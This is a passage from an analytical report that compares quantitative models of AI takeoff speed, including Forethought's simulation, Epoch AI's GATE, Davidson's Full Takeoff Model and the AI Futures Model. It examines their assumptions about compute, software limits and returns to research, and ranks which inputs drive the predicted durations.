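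Forethought's assumption that software and compute each account for half of AI progress also looks doubtful. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and Kaplan says outsiders have typically overestimated its training compute. The trend that Epoch AI assumed for GATE implies that the largest training run would have reached about 5 × 10^26 operations by the end of 2026 (own calculation).

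Kaplan describes one company, and others may have trained larger models. If his description holds across the field, a software intelligence explosion would speed up AI progress more than Forethought predicts. For example, if software supplied three quarters of recent progress instead of half, an eightfold speed-up in software with chips held constant would make overall progress six times as fast, instead of four times (own calculation). But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Training runs that use little compute may depend on a great deal of compute spent on experiments, so his account does not show that software would keep improving at the same rate without new chips.

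### Chips and spending during takeoff

Forethought holds compute constant once AI has taken over research, and calls this conservative. The assumption makes little difference over a single year. If compute kept growing at its recent pace, it would directly add half a year of progress per calendar year, on top of the three or more years of progress that Forethought expects from software. It would also allow more experiments. By the end of the year, research compute would have grown about 3.2-fold, which under Forethought's median exponents would make software progress about 40% faster (own calculations). Over five years, the direct contribution alone would be two and a half years of progress, so holding compute constant could seriously overstate the length of a slow takeoff.

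Constant compute also limits how quickly a company can train new models. In one variant of the simulation, Forethought assumes that training runs must halve in length each time the pace of software progress doubles, so developers have to use some of their improvements to shorten them. This barely changes the chance of three years of progress within one year. The chance of ten years of progress rises from 17% to 19%, because the rule also lets developers lengthen training runs when progress slows.

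In the variant that starts from today's AI, compute grows about 4,000-fold over five years, while the speed-up from AI rises from 10% to its full value. The chance of ten years of progress within one year rises to 32%. Forethought attributes the increase to the higher returns and more distant limits in this variant, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of compute itself.

The AI Futures Project now projects slower growth in compute and staff at the leading company than it did for AI 2027, which delays its median date for a superhuman coder by about a year. Treating experiment compute as a separate input delays that date by about another year. After coding is automated, growing compute mainly shortens the slowest takeoffs. The project thinks its model still underestimates the chance of a takeoff shorter than ten years, because AI in the model does not help to design or make chips.

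In Davidson's model, early automation tends to go with fast takeoff, because it leaves more chips for developers to add to the largest training run. Kokotajlo, however, suspects that late automation could make takeoff extremely fast. Companies would have accumulated vast numbers of chips by then, and the first methods to succeed would probably waste computation, so they would be easy to make more efficient.

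#### The planner's bill for growing too fast

GATE's planner chooses how much to spend on chips, starting from $200 billion a year, and pays more for each one if it expands quickly. Let x be the compute added in a year as a share of the existing stock. With the formula in *GATE*, each unit of compute then costs

((1 + ax)^χ − 1) / (χax)

times as much as it would under very slow expansion. The timescale a is two years and the exponent χ is 4. The results are own calculations:

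| Compute added in a year, as a share of the stock | Cost per unit, relative to very slow expansion |
|---|---|
| 30%, which only replaces worn-out chips | 2.3 |
| 50% | 3.8 |
| 100% | 10 |
| 200% | 39 |

Some evidence supports the timescale. A study of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020 found that they took 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region, to go from the start of construction to production. The exponent is based on a judgement that chip production is much harder to expand than ordinary capital, for which Epoch AI uses an exponent of 2.

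The worked example in the paper doesn't match its formula, so it is an unreliable guide for anyone changing these settings. For a planner who spends the value of the whole stock in one year, with a timescale of one year and an exponent of 2, the example gives a loss to adjustment costs of about 70%. The formula gives 27%, or 63% with the default settings (own calculations).

Adjustment costs lengthen takeoff by making it more expensive to build chips quickly when AI becomes most useful. GATE's planner avoids some of this expense by building early, because it knows what is coming. Real investors cannot be as confident about the future, so GATE's default version probably makes automation arrive too soon. Epoch AI offers an optional setting in which the planner is unsure how much compute automation requires, and expects this uncertainty to reduce investment. Greenblatt nevertheless thought GATE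 showed better than other models how revenue from AI automation pays for new chip factories.

Better chip designs also take effect slowly in GATE, because they apply only to newly built chips. The existing stock wears out at 30% a year, so if the stock isn't growing, a new design takes several years to replace the old ones.

#### When investors wake up

In the Full Takeoff Model, investors recognise AI's potential when automation reaches 6%. Until then, labour and capital for hardware research grow at about 4% a year and human labour for software research at about 20%. Afterwards, these rates rise to about 17% and 25%. Davidson guesses that world spending on AI chips would then double every three years. He bases this on chip makers' revenue, the time needed to build factories and the expansion of munitions production in wartime.

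Developers also devote a growing share of the world's chips to the largest training run. Davidson says this share would triple each year, but he also gives its growth rate as 72%, which would only double it. The lower figure fits the rest of his calculation, in which effective compute for the largest run grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first and by 0.4 once the share stops rising (own calculation).

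A simple calculation based on human investment alone gives a takeoff of about eight years for a gap of four orders of magnitude. The full simulation adds further bottlenecks, which raise this to about 12 years, but AI's contribution to research and the economy then cuts it to about five.

The wake-up's effect on takeoff duration is less obvious than its effect on the date of full automation, because it comes before 20% automation, when Davidson starts measuring takeoff. If investors wake up long before then, developers may already have claimed most of the chips they can get, and growth during the measured takeoff has to come from slower sources. In 2023, Davidson thought developers' share of chips could still rise by three to four orders of magnitude, but he expected that room for growth to shrink to one to two orders of magnitude by 2030.

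The 6% trigger looks too late. In 2023, when Davidson thought AI could automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks, he put investment in AI at tens of billions of dollars a year. Epoch AI loosely estimated 2024 spending on compute at about $200 billion, based on the total spending of major AI companies. This suggests that investors respond to what they expect AI to do, not only to what it can already do.

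### How far software can improve

Epoch AI sets the most restrictive cap. The parameter table in *GATE* limits software to 10,000 times its 2025 efficiency, although the accompanying explanation gives 100,000. Users can choose anything from 50 to 100 million. Epoch AI calls the number highly speculative and offers three arguments:

- **A minimum size for an image classifier.** A theoretical result about how many parameters a smooth function needs suggests that a program could learn to sort images into 1,000 categories with about 10^11 operations. The best system on that test used 4 × 10^21, so there may be room for ten orders of magnitude.
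- **The human brain.** A person's brain performs about 10^24 operations in 30 years, 12 orders of magnitude fewer than Davidson's median requirement for training human-level AI.
- **The past trend.** Software improved by about four orders of magnitude in the decade after 2014, and Epoch AI thinks it more likely than not that it will improve by another four.

The default limit is based on the past trend, which is the weakest basis for a maximum. If software will probably improve by at least four more orders of magnitude, the best estimate of the limit must be above four. The classifier argument sets the limit too high because it counts only one picture per category as training data. The brain comparison is better than either, but it depends on Davidson's 10^36 and is at least as uncertain as that figure.

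To reach full automation in GATE, effective compute has to grow by about 8.3 orders of magnitude from the largest training run at the start of 2025, after allowing for the gains from running AI for longer. Under the low cap, software can supply at most four of these (own calculation), so the planner has to get the rest from more and better chips. This makes adjustment costs much more important than they would be under a higher cap.

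#### Forethought's comparison with human learning

Forethought estimates that software could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI takes over research. It assumes that a company would train such an AI with about 10^28 operations, 4 orders of magnitude more than human learning takes. Allowing for uncertainty in both numbers, it estimates that matching the efficiency of human learning would contribute 2 to 6 orders of magnitude to the total improvement.

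It then estimates how far human learning itself falls short of the limit:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Much more data for each connection in the brain | 10-fold | 100,000-fold |
| More of the data relevant to the work | 3-fold | 10-fold |
| Better-quality data | 3-fold | 300-fold |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3-fold | 100-fold |
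| Combining the best features of different human brains | 3-fold | 10-fold |
| Better learning algorithms | 3-fold | 30-fold |
| Better coordination between copies | 3-fold | 10-fold |

The largest factor comes from the scaling rule that developers should train language models on about 20 pieces of data per parameter. The brain has about 10^14 connections but receives only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, at one per second. If the rule applied to brains, a developer could match a brain with about 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation. Forethought accepts that the brain may follow a very different rule.

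Multiplying all the low estimates gives a gain of about four orders of magnitude, and multiplying all the high ones gives 14. Forethought lowers the 14 to 10 because 14 seems extreme and some of the gains may overlap. But the factors are unlikely to all be at their low ends or all at their high ends. If the seven factors were independent, about 80% of combinations would fall between 7 and 11 orders of magnitude (own calculation). Overlap would lower that range, so Forethought's midpoint of seven orders of magnitude is reasonable given its inputs. Those inputs are mostly guesses, and Forethought admits that the implied gains are much larger than any researchers have measured. In Epoch AI's data, the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2 improved 100-fold in three years, and Forethought doesn't know of any gain much larger than that.

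*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives an estimate of about 13 orders of magnitude, compared with the midpoint of 11 in Forethought's simulation six months later. One of the two extra orders comes from the earlier paper's larger assumed training run, of 10^29 operations, and the other from its higher upper estimate for improvements on human learning (own calculation).

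Both estimates therefore depend on how much training computation the AI needed. If companies can automate research with training runs closer to the 10^26 operations that Kaplan reports, software will already be nearer to the efficiency of human learning. The first part of Forethought's gap would shrink from four orders of magnitude to two, and the midpoint of the total gap from 11 orders to 9 (own calculation).

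#### Limits on chips, and other caps

Davidson and colleagues also estimate limits for hardware. Present chip technology could become about 200 times as energy-efficient, and a different technology might gain six orders of magnitude in efficiency before reaching the physical minimum energy needed to erase information. Chip production could grow by five orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth, and by nine more with all the energy of the sun. Together with software, this leaves room for 24 orders of magnitude of growth on Earth. Limits on chips are therefore unlikely to end a takeoff early.

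GATE caps the improvement in computation per dollar at 100,000-fold, which seems an order of magnitude too high. Epoch AI describes present chips in terms of 16-bit arithmetic and works out an energy limit for it, but then bases the cap on the limit for 4-bit arithmetic, which is 16 times as high. The 16-bit limit would allow about a 10,000-fold improvement (own calculation).

The Full Takeoff Model bases its software limit on the brain, which leaves room for about 12 orders of magnitude of improvement over 2020 algorithms at Davidson's median requirement. It caps spending on the largest training run at about 1% of world output. In the AI Futures Model, AI approaches the "limits of intelligence" only after the milestones that define takeoff. The AI Futures Project finds that these limits slow progress somewhat but usually have little effect on the time to superintelligence.

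#### Slowing down before the cap

In GATE, software progress slows in proportion to the remaining distance to a cap, measured in orders of magnitude, so software never quite reaches the cap. If the cap is a 10,000-fold improvement, software is halfway there after a 100-fold improvement, and the same research effort on software of the same difficulty then produces half as much growth as it did at the start. Forethought lowers the returns to research in the same linear way. Greenblatt found it unclear how GATE handles falling returns near the limit. The published formula shows how, but neither modelling team has evidence that the decline is linear. Forethought says that returns could collapse far from the limit, if further gains required enormous experiments, or could hold up until software is within a factor of ten of it.

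Ho and colleagues' estimate allows a rough test of GATE's cap. At sixfold a year with no slowdown, software would reach a cap of 10,000 times its efficiency at the start of 2025 after 5.1 years, in early 2030, and a cap of 100,000 times in mid-2031. By December 2026 it would have improved about 30-fold, and at that level GATE's formula cuts the growth from a given research effort by more than a third. If the formula is right, growth that started at sixfold a year would improve efficiency only about 340-fold by early 2030 (own calculations).

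The test works only if the cap and the growth rate refer to the same kind of efficiency. Epoch AI based its default on measurements in which software improved 2.5-fold a year, and the sixfold rate may include gains that those measurements leave out, such as improvements after the main training run. If the two rates describe the same progress in different units, software would reach the cap after ten years instead of five, and the cap in the broader unit would be about 60 million instead of 10,000 (own calculations).

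Researchers usually measure efficiency by how little computation they need to match an existing system, but Forethought's 6 to 16 orders of magnitude describe how much more capable a system could become with the *same* computation. Developers could run out of ways to reduce the computation that today's systems need while still finding ways to make large systems better. Even if software reached GATE's cap in 2030 by the usual measure, it could therefore still be many orders of magnitude below Forethought's limit.

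## Which differences account for the different takeoff durations

Takeoff duration depends on how far AI has to improve between two milestones and how quickly it improves, and the models differ on both. Several modellers have tested which of their inputs matter most, but each worked within a single framework, so their results only partly explain why the models disagree.

### From eight years to three in the Full Takeoff Model

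Davidson worked out takeoff duration in stages, from 20% to 100% automation of cognitive tasks:

| Version of the calculation | Takeoff duration |
|---|---|
| Toy model with rising human investment and no help from AI | 8 years |
| Full model with best-guess inputs and no help from AI | 12 years |
| Full model with best-guess inputs and help from AI | 5 years |
| Random simulations, which tend to have a narrower effective FLOP gap | about 4 years |
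| The same simulations, if research may be easier to automate than other work | about 3 years |

AI's help makes the largest difference, shortening takeoff by a factor of 2.4. Every other step changes the result by a factor of 1.5 or less (own calculation). But the number of years each step saves depends on the order of the steps. A narrower gap would probably have saved more than one year if Davidson had introduced it before AI's help.

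Most of the acceleration comes late. In the median results, software takes 2.4 years to double when full automation is five years away, 1.2 years when it is two years away, and about ten weeks when it is one year away. Human investment therefore determines the speed of much of a long takeoff, and AI's help mainly shortens the end.

Takeoff duration increases more than proportionally with the size of the gap. With human investment alone, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about eight years, while crossing two takes two or three. Developers can cover roughly the first order of magnitude quickly by using a larger share of the world's chips for the largest training run. Davidson attributes most simulated takeoffs of under a year to a small gap combined with plenty of room to raise this share, and to AI having already automated much of AI research when takeoff begins.

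He also changed each input from a conservative to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The inputs with the largest effect on takeoff speed were, in order:

1. the training requirement for full automation
2. the effective FLOP gap
3. the parallel penalty in research
4. the returns to software research
5. how much easier research is to automate than the rest of the economy
6. how strongly unautomated tasks hold back research
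7. how far longer running time can make up for a smaller training run

Epoch AI, which ran the simulations, calls this sensitivity analysis "superficial". The ranking of the inputs depends partly on how wide a range Davidson gave each one, and the range for the training requirement is enormous. The training requirement also affects some measures of takeoff less than others. When Davidson lowered its median by five orders of magnitude, the median takeoff duration fell by 41% for tasks in the wider economy but only 14% for research tasks, from 4.3 to 3.7 years (percentages calculated for this report).

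Kokotajlo ran the model with his own values for three inputs, choosing a lower training requirement, a narrower gap and higher software returns. In that run, AI automated 4% of research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and growth became explosive in mid-2028. These inputs are the first, second and fourth on Davidson's list, so a large effect is unsurprising. Kokotajlo changed all three together, so his run does not separate their effects.

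### What the other modellers single out

The AI Futures Project says its newer model gives a lower chance of a fast takeoff mainly because research taste improves more slowly in it. At the median values, taste would have to improve 27% faster per doubling of effective compute to sustain an acceleration on its own, and 2.6 times as fast to match the feedback in the AI 2027 forecast (own calculations).

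The project's sensitivity analysis also points to this slope as the strongest influence on the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. Other inputs can stretch that interval beyond six and a half years:

- how far AI must surpass the best human researcher before it matches top experts in other fields
- how fast software was improving in 2024
- how much better the best researchers' taste is than the median researcher's
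- how much research slows down with a tenth of the compute
- how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research
- how good AI's research taste is when it first automates coding

The date of the Automated Coder depends on quite different inputs, chiefly the trend in time horizons and the horizon required for full automation of coding. The median date for the superhuman coder, a similar milestone, is about five years later in the project's new model than in its old one. About two of those years come from a smaller estimate of how much early AI speeds up research, and a programming error in the old model explains about half of the reduction in that estimate. Some of the disagreement between published models therefore comes from mistakes that comparing their stated parameter values would not reveal.

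Epoch AI names the training requirement, the gap, and the returns to hardware and software research as GATE's most important inputs. It bases this on its experience with the model and promised a proper sensitivity analysis later. The overlap with Davidson's list is weak confirmation, because GATE uses his approach to automation. Only Epoch AI's list includes hardware returns, which makes sense because, under GATE's default cap on software, chips supply more than half of the growth in effective compute before full automation.

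According to Forethought, the requirements for compressing AI progress into one year depend on how much progress is compressed. Compressing three years into one requires a large enough initial speed-up and returns high enough to keep progress from slowing too soon. Compressing ten years into one also requires software to be more than ten orders of magnitude from its limits, with returns that stay high until it gets close to them. Compressing thirty years into one would require either 30 orders of magnitude of improvement or a new paradigm that needs much less effective compute.

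The initial speed-up alone nearly accounts for Forethought's headline result, a 57% chance of three years of progress in one. If the pace then stayed constant, software would have to improve six times as fast as before, and Forethought's distribution gives a 60% chance of a speed-up at least that large. For ten years of progress, there is a 60% chance that the limit is far enough away and a 58% chance that r starts above 1. Both hold in about 35% of cases, but the simulation produces ten years of progress in only 18%, because r falls well before software reaches the limit (own calculations).

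Forethought estimates a 20% chance of a takeoff faster than the AI 2027 median. It treats the AI 2027 path as ten years of progress in thirteen months, with six years in the first eight months and four in the next five. Its own model gives roughly a 20% chance of progress at least that fast. The estimate therefore depends on a rough conversion from milestones into years of progress, as well as on the speed of progress in each model. If superintelligence required only six years of progress, Forethought's model would give a higher chance of reaching it in thirteen months.

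### Changing one input at a time

None of these tests combines inputs from several models in one equation. Forethought's recursion allows this for the period after full automation. All results in this part are this report's own calculations.

The test measures how long software takes to double 20 times, which is a millionfold improvement. In Forethought's units, this equals two and a half years of overall progress at the recent pace. Ignoring limits, the calculation has three steps:

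1. Divide the recent doubling time of software by the research speed-up. With three months and a speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes 0.375 months.
2. Calculate how long each doubling takes relative to the last: q = 2^(λα × (1/r − 1)). With λα at 0.3 and r at 1.2, q is 2^(−0.05), or 0.966.
3. Add up the 20 doublings: total = first doubling × (1 − q^20) / (1 − q). Here q^20 is 0.5, so the total is 0.375 × 14.7, or 5.5 months.

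The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at these values.

| Input changed | New value | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.5 months |
| Returns to research, r | 2.1, from the AI 2027 forecast | 3.2 months |
| | 0.8, from the AI Futures Model | 13 months |
| | 0.63, converted from the Full Takeoff Model | 30 months |
| Research speed-up | 2, Forethought's low end | 22 months |
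| | 5, from the AI 2027 forecast | 8.8 months |
| | 32, Forethought's high end | 1.4 months |
| Recent doubling time of software | 16 months, as in GATE's documentation | 29 months |
| Parallel exponent, λα | 0.15 | 6.4 months |
| | 0.6 | 4.2 months |

Whether the strength of the feedback, r, or the speed-up has more effect on takeoff duration depends on whether the comparison uses the models' central values or one model's full range. Across the AI Futures Project's two models and Forethought's, the central values of r run from 0.8 to 2.1, which changes the duration by a factor of four. Forethought's range for the speed-up changes it by a factor of 16. Forethought's full range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6, changes it by a factor of about 200, from over 40 years to two and a half months.

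The 16-month row exaggerates the effect of the starting rate, because Epoch AI and Forethought measure software in different units. After Forethought's conversion, 16 months becomes eight, and the run takes 15 months instead of 29.

The effect of GATE's cap also depends on the units. The cap is a 10,000-fold improvement, or 13.3 doublings, so it would stop the run about two thirds of the way through. But if each software doubling in Forethought's sense counts as half a doubling of training efficiency, the whole run is about a thousandfold improvement by GATE's measure and would finish below the cap. By that point, GATE's formula would still have cut the growth from a given research effort to a quarter.

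#### Why AI 2027 is faster than Forethought

The AI 2027 forecast combines stronger feedback than Forethought's simulation with a smaller initial speed-up. Over 20 doublings, the two differences almost cancel. An r of 2.1 with a speed-up of 5 gives 5.2 months, compared with 5.5 for Forethought's median. (The match is rough, because the modellers measure the speed-up against different baselines.)

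The difference appears over longer stretches, where Forethought's limits on software start to matter. With its median values and chips held constant, the results are:

| Software doublings | Progress at the recent pace | Time without a limit | Time with Forethought's median limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.5 years | 5.5 months | 6.1 months |
| 40 | 5 years | 8.3 months | 15 months |
| 60 | 7.5 years | 9.6 months | nearly 14 years |

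With the AI 2027 values and no software limit, 60 doublings take 5.8 months, barely longer than 20 doublings take. If superintelligence requires more than about five years of progress, most of the difference between the two forecasts therefore comes from the limit and the fall in r as software approaches it. If superintelligence requires much less progress, the forecasts should nearly agree.

#### What the recursion leaves out

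The recursion cannot reproduce the AI Futures Model, which measures takeoff from the point when AI has automated only coding and assumes that compute keeps growing. With r set to 0.8, the recursion gives 13 months, while the AI Futures Model's median time from automated coding to superintelligence is several years. Part of that time is spent raising AI's research taste to the level of the best humans.

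Growing compute would shorten slow takeoffs far more than fast ones. If compute for experiments grew 3.2-fold a year, the run with an r of 0.8 would take about 11 months instead of 13, and the run with an r of 0.4 would take under nine years instead of more than 40. These figures include only the benefit of more experiments, though new chips would also add to effective compute directly.

The recursion also treats every software gain as immediately useful. With an r of 2.1, the last of the 20 doublings takes about a day and a half, far less than it takes to train a large model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that infinite growth in finite time is much harder to reach once a model includes the length of the feedback cycle, because each cycle must then shrink towards zero quickly enough. Progress could still keep accelerating without reaching that point. *GATE* also has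 no delay between a software gain and its use, since Epoch AI treats all training as one continuous run.

If a company can use its software gains only every three months, when it finishes a new model, the 20 doublings take about six and a half months instead of three with an r of 2.1, and about 19 months instead of 13 with an r of 0.8. The delay roughly doubles the duration of the faster takeoff but lengthens the slower one by less than half, so disagreement about r changes the predicted duration by a smaller factor than in the recursion without delays.

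### The main drivers before full automation

For the stretch from partial to full automation, the evidence supports this order:

1. **The distance in effective compute.** The training requirement and the gap come first on Davidson's list and also appear on Epoch AI's. They also explain most of the difference between the two models. Davidson's best-guess run covers four orders of magnitude in five years, or 0.8 a year. GATE covers about 8.3 in nine years, or 0.9 a year (own calculation). GATE's interval is longer because AI has further to go, including more than two orders of magnitude before automation starts to rise.
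2. **How much AI speeds up research along the way.** This depends on the parallel penalty, the software returns and how easily AI can take over research tasks. Together with AI's effect on the economy, it cuts Davidson's takeoff from 12 years to five.
3. **Growth in chips and spending.** This drives much of the early progress, and it matters most when the gap is small enough for developers to cross by using more of the existing chips. No investment growth rate appears among Davidson's seven most important inputs.
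4. **Substitution between tasks.** This affects how much partial automation helps, but it comes sixth on Davidson's list, and other modellers also found that it changed their results less than they expected.

The second- and third-ranked differences are close in importance. If automation speeds up research only near the end of takeoff, as in Davidson's median results, investment affects the length of a long takeoff more than his ranking suggests.

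### The main drivers after full automation

Once AI does all AI research, the order changes:

1. **Returns to research.** In the AI Futures Model, this mostly means how fast research taste improves. Low returns have a much larger effect than high ones. In the 20-doubling test, halving r from 1.2 to 0.6 makes takeoff about seven times as long, while doubling it to 2.4 makes takeoff a little more than half as long: three months instead of five and a half (own calculation).
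2. **The research speed-up at the start.** This changes the whole duration in proportion. It can matter more than r over the first two or three years' worth of progress, before the acceleration has had much time to build up.
3. **How much progress superintelligence requires, and how close software is to its limits.** These hardly matter for a short stretch. Over 20 doublings, moving the limit from the near end of Forethought's range to the far end only shortens takeoff from 7.0 to 5.9 months (own calculation). Beyond about five years' worth of progress, they can matter more than anything else.
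4. **Growth in compute.** This matters little if takeoff lasts a few months, but it can decide whether a fading software explosion leads to superintelligence within years or within decades.
5. **The starting growth rate and the parallel penalty.** Modellers disagree widely about the starting rate, but much of the disagreement disappears in common units. The parallel penalty has little effect if r and the initial speed-up stay fixed.

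This list omits substitution between labour and compute because Forethought's recursion allows only the Cobb-Douglas value, ρ = 0. A sufficiently negative ρ would act like a falling r and could move substitution to the top of the list. The training requirement and the gap matter most before full automation. They affect the period after it only indirectly, through how many chips companies own and how much software has already improved when that period begins.

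### Inputs that move together

Testing inputs one at a time treats them as independent, but evidence about one is often evidence about another. Suppose companies find it very hard to fit AI into existing jobs. This could widen the gap between partial and full automation, make human bottlenecks more severe, and make it uneconomic to run AI for longer on each task. In Davidson's model, a wider gap with the same training requirement brings full automation sooner. If the other two inputs change as well, full automation could come later.

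Davidson partly anticipated this problem. In his random simulations, fast investment growth in one area of AI is strongly correlated with fast growth in the others, and a high training requirement is moderately correlated with a wide gap and slow investment growth. He suspects that he made these correlations too strong, which would make extreme takeoffs too common. But he never sampled values outside his conservative and aggressive limits, which makes extremes too rare. His ranking of inputs doesn't include these correlations, because he varied one input at a time and held the others fixed.

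Forethought samples r and the parallel exponent λα independently, which makes β rise with λα. It defends this choice because its best evidence is about r itself. If past data show that r is 2, a higher λα must come with a higher β to fit the data. Forethought thinks a more sophisticated method is possible but doubts that it would change the main result.

This is a good reply if you trust the estimate of r, but Forethought adjusted its measured value several times by judgement, so its evidence for r is not much firmer than its evidence for β. If β is held at 0.25, moving λα from 0.15 to 0.6 also raises r from 0.6 to 2.4. The time taken by the 20 doublings then falls from 16 months to less than two, compared with a fall from 6.4 to 4.2 months when r is held fixed (own calculation). With the same evidence, the parallel exponent is therefore a minor input if r is held fixed and a major one if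 β is.

The parallel exponent should also affect the initial speed-up. By Forethought's formula, 30 times as many researchers multiply the pace of progress by 30^(λα), which is 1.7 at the low end of the range and 7.7 at the high end. But Forethought describes no link between the exponent and the initial speed-up in its simulation. If they were linked and r were fixed at 1.2, the 20 doublings would take between 1.5 and 11 months (own calculation). In Davidson's model, the parallel penalty determines how much a sudden increase in AI labour speeds up research. This may help explain why the penalty comes third on Davidson's list, while Forethought calls it less important than its other inputs.

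Inputs can also interact so that one has no visible effect until another changes. At the central estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reducing the efficiency returns by about 6% rules out a software explosion, however fast capabilities improve. The capability returns could fall by more than two thirds before affecting the result (own calculation). Testing one input at a time would therefore make capability returns look almost irrelevant, even though an explosion is impossible without them.

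Modellers can also disagree about which links between variables a model should include. Kokotajlo, for example, doubts the link between early automation and fast takeoff in his own group's model.

These objections cast more doubt on the lower places in both rankings than on the top ones. The training requirement and the gap tend to rise together, so the case for ranking them first is stronger if they are treated as a single distance. After full automation, the parallel exponent could move up to second or third place, but largely because it changes r and the initial speed-up, which already rank first and second.

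### Precise results from guessed inputs

Forethought's 57% comes from a simulation with thousands of runs, which makes it look more exact than its inputs justify. A critic argued that the simulation's detail and formality would lead readers to overestimate the evidence behind it, especially the evidence about the limits of software.

Forethought accepts much of this. It describes its model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, warns of "garbage in, garbage out", and advises readers to trust at most one significant figure. It thinks its broad result is more robust, namely that progress over a year could easily average more than three times the recent pace, and possibly more than ten times, but not 30 times without a major new paradigm. Davidson, who co-wrote the paper, agreed that lay readers could easily be misled and added further warnings. But he argued that removing the simulation would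 make the forecast worse, because explicit equations let readers check the reasoning and replace inputs they disagree with, and because a simulation is more accurate than intuition at working out what a set of assumptions implies.

The AI Futures Project similarly defends modelling as a way to make its members' views explicit and find out which arguments matter most, though its members still adjust the results by judgement. Epoch AI recommends GATE for studying the general pattern of automation and considers its exact numbers much less reliable. It also warns that the program that searches for the planner's best investments can fail for some combinations of inputs. A large effect from changing one setting may therefore be a numerical error.

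The defence is a convincing reason to publish a model, but readers cannot tell from a warning which results to trust. Sensitivity rankings depend on ranges that are also guesses, so an input can look important simply because the modeller was very unsure about it. Changing each input by the same percentage avoids this problem. In the 20-doubling test, raising r by 20% shortens takeoff by 20%, and raising the speed-up by 20% shortens it by 17% (own calculation), so the two inputs matter about equally for small changes. The reason to put r first is that its effect is much larger when r is low, which does not depend on anyone's choice of range.

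Judgements made outside the model can also affect predicted takeoff duration as much as the inputs do. Davidson's adjustments for sudden jumps and for delays raised his probability of a takeoff shorter than a year by about ten percentage points, and lengthened takeoff in general by about 30%. That 30% is about as large as the effect of the fifth input on his list, which lets research be easier to automate than other work. A sensitivity analysis of the model's parameters can't rank these adjustments, because no parameter represents them.
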